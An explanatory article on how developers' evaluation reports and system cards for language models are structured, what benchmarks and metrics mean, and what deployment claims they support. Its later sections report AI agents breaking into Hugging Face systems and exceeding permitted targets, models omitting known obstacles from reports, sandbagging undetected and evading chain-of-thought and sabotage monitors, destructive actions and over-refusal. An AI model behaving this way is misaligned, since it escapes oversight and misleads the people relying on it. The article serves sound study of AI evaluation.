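# How evaluation reports of released language models are organised, and what they can show about use in practice

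## What is an evaluation report, and what is a deployment claim?

An evaluation report is a published account of what someone tested in an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system, how they tested it and what they found. For general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, most evaluation reports come from the companies that build the models, usually on or near the day of release. People use these reports to make decisions. A hospital may want to know whether an assistant will summarise records correctly, and a government may want to know whether someone could use the same assistant to build a weapon. An answer to either question is a deployment claim, which is a statement about how a released system will perform or behave in use, beyond the cases that anyone tested. Test results are evidence for such claims, and the strength of that evidence depends on both the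 test and the claim.

### What goes into a score

MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is one of the simplest of these tests. It is a fixed set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A tester puts each question to the model, checks its answer against an answer key and reports the percentage of correct answers. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published in June 2024, gives a top score of 90.4%.

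A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Each question is a test item, and each attempt at a question is a trial. The metric is the quantity the tester computes from the marked answers, in this case accuracy, the share of correct answers. The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and context during the test. For MMLU, it does little more than paste the question into a prompt and read off a letter; for a programming test, it also has to supply files and a place to run code. "Evaluation" can mean the whole exercise, but usage varies. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses the word for the set of tasks itself. It notes that others call the set a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the overall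 activity.

The 2024 addendum gives three MMLU scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic measured 90.4% when the prompt contained five example questions and the model reasoned step by step before answering, 88.7% with only the examples, and 88.3% with only the reasoning. A score therefore applies to a system under test, meaning the exact combination of model version, settings, tools and safeguards that produced it, and changing any part can change the score.

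A reader can learn little from a percentage alone. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) lists what the sentence "the model achieved 82 percent accuracy" omits, including the dataset version, prompt format, scoring method, model version, uncertainty and date. "Accuracy" can also mean two things. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider range of similar questions that the set is supposed to represent. It adds that evaluators may not make clear which of the two they are estimating.

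### Model cards, system cards and stand-alone reports

Evaluation results appear in several kinds of document, which differ in what they cover. A model card gives a model's version, intended uses and test results. A system card describes a model together with the safeguards and the product around it. A stand-alone evaluation report describes a single inquiry. Examples are the joint report by the US and UK government AI safety institutes on OpenAI's o1 model, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate risk assessment with the same date as the system card for the model it discusses.

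The distinction matters because one model can be used in many systems. The AI Research Center notes that the same language model might run a document search, a customer-service assistant or a writing tool. The instructions, filters and tool permissions around the model can change its performance and risks even when the model itself is unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a system that combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them. The main evaluations in its system card covered particular models within that system.

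A document's title does not reliably show what kind of document it is. Anthropic's documentation site lists a "Claude 3 model card" next to a "Claude 3.7 system card". The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that on 6 February the company changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13, but an entry four days later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card". Google DeepMind divides the material among several documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a short model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of eight release documents from four companies. The model card states that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of Google's critical capability levels, but the definitions of those levels are in the report on severe risks.

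### Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the testers help it do its best. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nothing forces the behaviour, such as whether it deletes files nobody asked it to delete. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring prevent harmful use.

A model that knows enough chemistry to help make a nerve agent, but reliably refuses to, does well on a safeguard evaluation. It may score close to zero on a capability evaluation made of the same questions, because every refusal counts as a wrong answer, and a careless reader would conclude that it knows no chemistry. Anthropic described this difficulty in the 2024 addendum. Its testers used internal techniques to get answers without refusals and estimate how the model would have performed without its safety training.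 The company conceded that the estimate might still be too low, since the training could make the model hedge. Later practice is more direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, includes analyses of a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards.

A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is also a sign of risk. According to Samadi's summary of Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, Meta placed the model's chemistry and biology capability in a likely high-risk category before safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable after them. Both findings can be true because the first is about the model without safeguards and the second is about the model with them. The second finding depends on the safeguards staying in place, which nobody can ensure once a developer has released a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for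 anyone to download. The checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes the warning that safety properties do not automatically carry over to models that others derive from such a release.

Propensity, meaning what a model tends to do unasked, also varies separately. A model that can break into computers may hardly ever try to do so unasked, yet still be easy to talk into it. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date "by essentially all available measures", meaning that it behaved most nearly as its developers intended. In the same passage, the company said that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. An estimate of harm therefore needs to account for both how often a model behaves badly and how capable it is.

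### How the documents grew

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to each released model, much shorter than today's model cards. The proposal was partly a response to cases such as commercial face recognition, where researchers found only after the products were in use that they made more errors on darker-skinned women. The proposed card has nine sections, which cover, among other things, intended and out-of-scope uses, metrics, evaluation data and results for separate groups of people. One sample warning is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The paper's two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Each had one job, so a short list of proper and improper uses was feasible, as it is not for a general-purpose language model.

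The term "system card" was in use at Meta by February 2022, when *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document giving an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. In March 2023 OpenAI used the name for something closer to today's system cards. Its *GPT-4 System Card* described the safety problems the company saw in the model, then the steps it had taken before release. The document ran to 60 pages, according to the LessWrong post *GPT-4*. Samadi credits the GPT-4 card with helping to establish the genre, and notes that OpenAI called its mitigations limited and, in some cases, brittle.

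Anthropic's documents show how fast the length then increased. The addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has eight pages, two of them references. The Claude 4 card of 2025 has 124 pages, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 212, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) gives 244 for Mythos Preview two months later. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, sets the six pages of 2024 directly against the 200-odd of 2026. That contrast is somewhat unfair, since the 2024 document only updated the longer Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*|

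 from earlier that year. Between full cards, though, the length still roughly doubled within a year, from Claude 4 to Mythos Preview.

Unlike the 2019 card, the longer documents give the developer's reasons for releasing a model or holding it back. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview and gave it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making it generally available. Samadi argues that readers now need a clearer account of how the evidence supports the claims more than they need longer documents.

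### Five kinds of deployment claim

Deployment claims differ in what they assert, and evidence that supports one kind may leave another open.

The simplest evaluation results show how well a system performs a task. In the 2024 addendum, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal programming evaluation. The testers took the problems from real changes to open-source software, typically involving three or four files, and counted a solution as correct if it passed tests the model could not see. This is fair evidence that the model can repair well-specified faults in code that has good tests. It is weaker evidence that the model will complete two-thirds of the work at a company whose requests are vague and whose code has few tests.

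A claim about how often the system will fail also depends on the mix of requests it will receive. The addendum reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refused 1.7% of harmless requests from XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch exaggerated caution, and 11.0% of those from WildChat, a collection of logged conversations with ChatGPT. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, wrongly refused 33.1% and 6.6% respectively. The newer model was therefore far better on one set and worse on the other, and neither result can be treated as its overall refusal rate. More recently, *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. A drop of that size is good evidence of improvement on the test, but the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 0.8%.

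Developers also claim that one model is better than another. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted Mythos Preview ahead of the best listed competitor in 17 of 18 published comparisons, but noted that all the figures came from Anthropic and that nobody had independently verified them. Comparisons also depend on test conditions. In 2024 Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a new standard on MMLU, and the model's 90.4% was the highest score in Anthropic's table. But the table lists scores for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o under only one prompting method, and there GPT-4o led by 88.7% to 88.3%. The International Network advises evaluators always to grade answers in the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance, so readers need to know which comparison the developer made.

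Some claims place a system below a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Such claims are hard to support with a list of successes because they assert that something is absent. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any prior model. In 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for weapons-related capability, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution.

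Judgements of risk sometimes rest on comparisons with earlier models. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Any error in the earlier assessment carries over to a judgement made this way. By September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

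Whether a system is fit for a particular use depends on the user as much as on the model. The International Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones, so a system with the same overall accuracy for both can suit the first and fail the second. Neither employer can tell from a lead on public benchmarks whether the system meets its needs. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organisations that want to build evaluations around their own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. An employer who followed the method would test the screening software on applications like those the employer receives, and would count the strong candidates rejected separately from the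 weak ones let through.

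## How are evaluations sorted by task, performance and intended use?

Evaluators sort tests by what the model had to do, how the testers scored its work, and what use they had in mind. A reader who knows one of these can infer little about the other two, so an employer choosing among published tests needs to know all three.

### By task

Knowledge tests include MMLU and the harder GPQA, a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are difficult to answer even with a web search. Reasoning tests, which include most mathematics tests, require the model to work through several steps. In coding tests, the model writes or repairs software, which the testers then run. In agentic tests, it uses tools to carry out a longer job. For example, in Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 it does scientific work through a computer's command line.

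Domain tests cover the work of a profession. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of two models released in November 2026, describes a legal test called Harvey LAB-AA v1.1. The model receives a detailed brief and several source documents, and must produce work that meets every requirement. Safety tests cover matters such as harmful requests, social bias and damaging actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on disallowed content, accidental destruction of data and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals.

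These groups overlap, since a legal assignment also takes knowledge and reasoning. A benchmark's label can also be broader than what it tests. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) considers a benchmark for "agentic tool use" that samples only behaviour a program can easily score, such as whether the model's calls to other software succeed. Such a test would lack content validity, meaning that it would not cover the full range of what it is meant to measure.

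*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published in 2022 by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, separated tasks from measures by arranging them in a grid. Each row was a scenario, meaning a task in a particular setting, such as summarising news articles or judging whether a film review was favourable. Each column was one of seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness (whether small changes to the input, such as typing errors, make the answer worse), fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. With 16 core scenarios, the grid had 112 cells, and the team filled 98 of them. Readers could see when a model was accurate but badly calibrated on the same questions, and which combinations the team had not measured.

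Two people who name the same benchmark may not mean the same test. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this problem with a reporting system that collects published results and gives each score a five-level path. The paper's example is the statement that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH".

| Level | What it identifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
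| Composite | A named collection that includes the benchmark, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the score comes from MATH-500 rather than another test in the family, that it belongs to a collection run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, and that 0.994 is a share of correct answers. It does not establish how well GPT-5 does on the test, because Reuel and colleagues report in an appendix that scores published by three organisations range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest score is also from Artificial Analysis, and it differs slightly from the 99.4% in the paper's example. The path leaves out the prompts and settings, which can explain such gaps.

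Evaluation Cards also sorts its 635 benchmarks with 18 tags, and a benchmark can have several. Six tags name subjects: law, finance, mathematics, software engineering, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. There is no tag for health. Three tags are for kinds of reasoning (logical, applied and commonsense), and two are for knowledge and core language skills. Safety, robustness, hallucination, agentic tests and multimodal tests (which involve images or sound as well as text) have one tag each. The last two tags are "general" and "other". The list mixes different kinds of category. Law is a subject, "agentic" describes a way of working, and robustness, which HELM treated as a metric, is here a type of test.

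The tags help with searching, but they are weak evidence of what a test measures. Reuel and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assign the tags from the benchmarks' names alone, then inspected the results and changed 17. The model had put JudgeBench under law, apparently because of the word "judge", although the benchmark tests how well language models grade other models' answers. It had also put PathMCQA, a set of pathology questions, under commonsense reasoning, and the reviewers moved it to natural sciences and knowledge.

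### By performance

Accuracy gives every question the same weight, so it does not show which questions a model got wrong or how serious the errors were. A model that fails every algebra question can have the same score as one whose errors are spread evenly. Guessing also earns marks, because a random choice among four options is right about 25% of the time.

A pass rate is the share of tasks in which the work passes a set of checks, so its meaning depends on how strict the checks are. On Harvey LAB-AA, any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's main result on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, uses partial credit, so a model can raise its score with work that someone would still have to finish.

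A score also depends on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.2⁵), but only about a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (0.8⁵). IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, which tests work with real spreadsheets and reports. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it answered each of them correctly four times out of five.

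To interpret a rate of unwanted behaviour, the reader needs to know how the testers chose the situations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to go beyond the targets it has permission to use. Without the safeguards of the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Because the situations were designed to provoke the behaviour, the 48% doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary work. The zero is also limited evidence. In a change log entry about its alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

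Developers sometimes give only a ratio. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. That is evidence of improvement, but Astra could have received 50 flags or 5,000, and the count also depends on what the monitor detects.

Testers often use pairwise preference ratings for work that has no answer key. In Artificial Analysis's AA-3D, people compare 3D objects that different models made from the same instructions and vote for the one they prefer. Testers often turn such votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess, in which a 100-point lead means the higher-rated player should win about 64% of the time. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first at its launch, ahead of Anthropic's Claude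 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol. A ranking like this does not show whether even the best object was good enough to use.

Another measure is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

Evaluations can report cost as well as score. Mynavi News reported that GPT-6.2 Sol about matched GPT-6 Astra, the larger model OpenAI had released in September, on Artificial Analysis's general index, at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. A model with a lower price per task can still cost more per successfully completed task. If a model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $2 on average, not counting the cost of finding the failures.

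Differences in how testers ran the models also affect cost comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK notes that Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a fallback model had taken over. Those nine tasks are about 7% of the test, so excluding them could affect a 5.5-point lead, but it could hardly explain the whole difference in cost.

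### By intended use

"Intended use" can refer to the model or to the test. A model's intended uses are the uses its developer offers it for. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work, and has a separate configuration of Astra for lawyers. The tests in its announcement correspond to these uses. They include the Harvey legal assignments, LifeVal for everyday tasks, and GDPval v2, an internal benchmark with projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design.

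Developers also rule out some uses. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI released the model for defensive security work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but blocked the creation of exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). A customer could not learn about these limits from the model's score on a hacking test.

A test's intended use is the decision it should inform. Researchers comparing models usually want every model tested under the same conditions. A developer deciding on a release needs to know how badly things could go. A buyer needs results for the finished product on the kind of work the buyer does. A regulator needs evidence on the risks named in the law, whether or not customers care about them.

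Different decisions call for different test conditions. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in the product, because most use happens at those settings. It ran its capability tests at the maximum setting to find an upper bound. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests on the base model without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour was good enough. These choices suit a decision about release, but a company planning to use a model at a middle reasoning setting with safeguards on would have no results for that configuration.

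### HealthBench as an example

HealthBench is a test of medical conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It has 5,000 scenarios covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Classified by task, it is a fairly narrow domain test, because the model only has to write a reply in a chat, not do other tasks such as summarising a patient's records or entering a prescription.

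HealthBench scores replies against about 48,000 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the replies. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, which makes the marking credible, though the doctors did not always agree. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.32. A reply can gain credit for clear writing and still contain a serious mistake, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the replies were safe to follow. HealthBench therefore includes a worst-case measure based on the least helpful reply a model gives.

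HealthBench is best suited to comparing models, or versions of one model. It is weaker evidence that a model can replace a doctor, even though OpenAI's newer models outscored the doctors' written answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI itself cautions that doctors do not normally answer medical questions in this form. A good score also does not mean that the developer offers the model for diagnosis.

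### Composite scores and tests with two meanings

Composite indices combine results from different kinds of task into one score. Mynavi News reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 57. Yet OpenAI says that Astra passed the Harvey legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. If that is right, a law firm that picked the top model on the index would get the weaker of the two for its work.

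An average also treats different kinds of results as equal. HELM began as a grid, but a later suite, HELM Capabilities, includes a single mean score. One version of GPT-4o had a mean of 0.634 but scored 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The mean gives a point for following instructions the same value as a point for answering science questions, though few users would value them equally. Reuel and colleagues display such means but exclude them from their own averages and leaderboards.

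Some tests count as evidence of both capability and danger. In Evaluation Cards, a language model tagged CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, as software engineering, and the reviewers added the safety tag. Android Central reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of attacking software. A security company could see those scores as a reason to buy the model, but they are also consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate its cybersecurity risk "critical" and restrict its use.

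A safety score can also mostly measure capability. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that general ability and model size often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. A developer can then report a gain in general ability as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

### Risks with hardly any tests

Sorting tests by category also shows which categories have almost no tests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: harmful manipulation; cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code's definition of loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably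 direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Prandi and colleagues examined how well common benchmarks cover these risks. They searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks these companies used, and selected five: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ, which tests for social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by experts, and left out coding and mathematics tests, which they judged to have little direct relevance to safety. This gave them 194,955 questions.

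The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that can contribute to systemic risk. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with all the listed capabilities and propensities that the question tested. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand to check the model's labels. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

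On average across the six sets, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, though one question could count under several headings. Only 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, related to loss of control. Of these, 813 came under "misalignment with human intent", and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Of the other 31, 15 were about power-seeking, 11 about a model's reasoning about itself and five about autonomy. There were no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research.

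A large count can be just as misleading. The study reports 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation, but only 642 questions tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Nearly all the rest tested hallucination or bias, which the researchers had counted as components of manipulation. They had to decide this themselves because the Code does not specify which capabilities belong to which risk.

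The study counts 115,700 questions from MMLU, whose standard test set has about 14,000, so most of that count appears to be training material distributed with the test. The experts' check was weaker for rare categories than the agreement figures suggest. Only five of the nearly 195,000 questions were on autonomy, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none, in which case it could not show whether the labelling model recognised them.

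The finding of zero is still believable for these six sets, because their questions have set answers and a model that only answers questions has no opportunity to copy itself or hide its actions from a supervisor. Caban cites the study as showing zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but six question sets cannot show that no tests for these risks exist elsewhere. Prandi and colleagues themselves say that companies commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from outside organisations. A survey of popular question sets would also miss work on these risks such as Anthropic's assessment of whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research.

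More recently, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) described the evidence on the relevant capabilities and propensities as "scattered and unevenly evaluated", a less severe finding than zero. Readers who want to know about loss of control will find little in a table of popular benchmarks and will have to look in the developers' safety reports and the work of outside testers.

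## What does a developer's safety report contain?

OpenAI and Anthropic both devote entire sections of their system cards to risks that popular benchmarks hardly cover, such as a model working around its instructions or speeding up AI research. The evidence includes benchmarks, exercises with human experts, and records of how company staff used the model. Few readers need the whole card, but they do need to know which section covers their question and whether the developer ran the tests in it on the finished product or on the bare model.

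### OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI published this card in November 2026. In his blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the card's four main parts and quotes the central findings.

The card opens with a safety overview, which summarises what has changed since the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI selected the overview's findings from the later parts, and some of them are unfavourable. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. They also resisted jailbreaks less well in testing, so OpenAI adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another program reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The overview gives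 the direction of each change, but readers have to look for its size in the later parts.

The next section, on internal deployment, describes the precautions OpenAI takes while its own staff use the model, and doesn't report tests. The September card for GPT-6 Astra describes such precautions in more detail. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of that model and monitored all work in which it used tools, with a system that alerts people who can stop a job. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. A reader can compare these precautions with those for an earlier model, but can't tell from them how often the monitoring catches anything.

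The second part is the preparedness assessment, named after OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This policy sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI determines which thresholds a model has reached mainly through capability evaluations, comparing the results with those of earlier models and with the written definition of each threshold. According to OpenAI's document on its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, a model can meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra against this definition using public and private benchmarks and expert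 judgement.

OpenAI decided that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released at that level. The scores behind such a decision can move in different directions. For example, Mowshowitz notes that results fell slightly on the biology tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level.

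The preparedness assessment also covers the safeguards that a model at these levels needs, with sections on safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, safeguards on realtime models, security controls and protection against distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs). In the GPT-6 Astra card two months earlier, jailbreak tests were in a separate part on robustness, after the part on model behaviour. The section numbers don't match, so a reader comparing the two models has to search by test name.

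The third part, on model safety and behaviour, covers how the model responds to difficult user requests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports results on its Production Benchmarks, which are conversations based on real use and chosen because existing models did not yet handle them well. OpenAI introduced them after models had come close to the top score on its older tests. The metric is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. Since a model could score perfectly by refusing everything, OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, but warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

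Test conditions can change within this part. OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. The under-18 results are closer to what a teenager would experience. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because they come from different systems.

The last part, on alignment and monitorability, covers whether the model does things nobody asked for and whether a supervisor would notice. It includes propensity evaluations and, for GPT-6.2, findings by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. OpenAI tests monitoring by instructing a model to evade it. GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Because the model was following instructions, these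 findings concern its capability, not its propensity. They still affect how much a reader should rely on the monitoring that OpenAI lists among its precautions near the start of the card.

### Anthropic's cards for Claude

Anthropic's recent cards follow much the same order. The table shows the layout of the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published three weeks before the card for Claude Opus 5.5. The company released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

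| Part | Pages | Question | Main kinds of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | Has the model crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds? | Exercises with people, automated tests, measures of research speed |
| Cyber | 14 | How well can it attack software, and do the safeguards prevent misuse? | Finding and exploiting flaws, attempts to get past the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Does it decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones? | Single messages and longer conversations |
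| Agentic safety | 13 | Does it behave safely when it has tools? | Malicious jobs, instructions hidden in material the model reads |
| Alignment | 49 | Does it do harmful things that nobody asked for? | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of staff use, study of the model's internal workings |
| Model welfare | 27 | How does the model respond to its own circumstances? | Automated interviews, choices between tasks |
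| Capabilities | 40 | How well does it do ordinary work? | Public and internal benchmarks |

Anthropic usually compares each model with earlier Claude models. When it includes other companies' models, it generally takes the figures from those companies' publications or public leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ.

The first part includes some of the most elaborate tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For Mythos 5.2, participants used the model to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the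 second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no participant's report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The two estimates suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, but they rest on people's guesses about working without it, not on measurements of people working that way. The low feasibility scores are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 remains below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed this conclusion.

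Readers of the cyber section need to know whether the safeguards were on. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests without safeguards, but that the two performed about equally with them. The first result is relevant to what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, and the second to what a customer can do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A customer's results in those fields may therefore come partly from a model other than the one they chose.

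The label "Mythos 5.1" on a result in Anthropic's September card doesn't show whether any filter was active during the test. The card's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity, but the section on how Anthropic ran the evaluations describes it as having "no safeguards".

The part on harmlessness has the same purpose as OpenAI's part on model behaviour. Anthropic calls the results for Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to those for Opus 5, but in longer conversations the newer model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its responses to single harmful requests were also slightly less safe, mainly when the requests were about illegal drugs. The instructions given to the model affect these results too. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its standing instructions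 include safety guidance, than through the programming interface without such instructions. A company that builds its own product on the model therefore can't assume it will get the same results as claude.ai.

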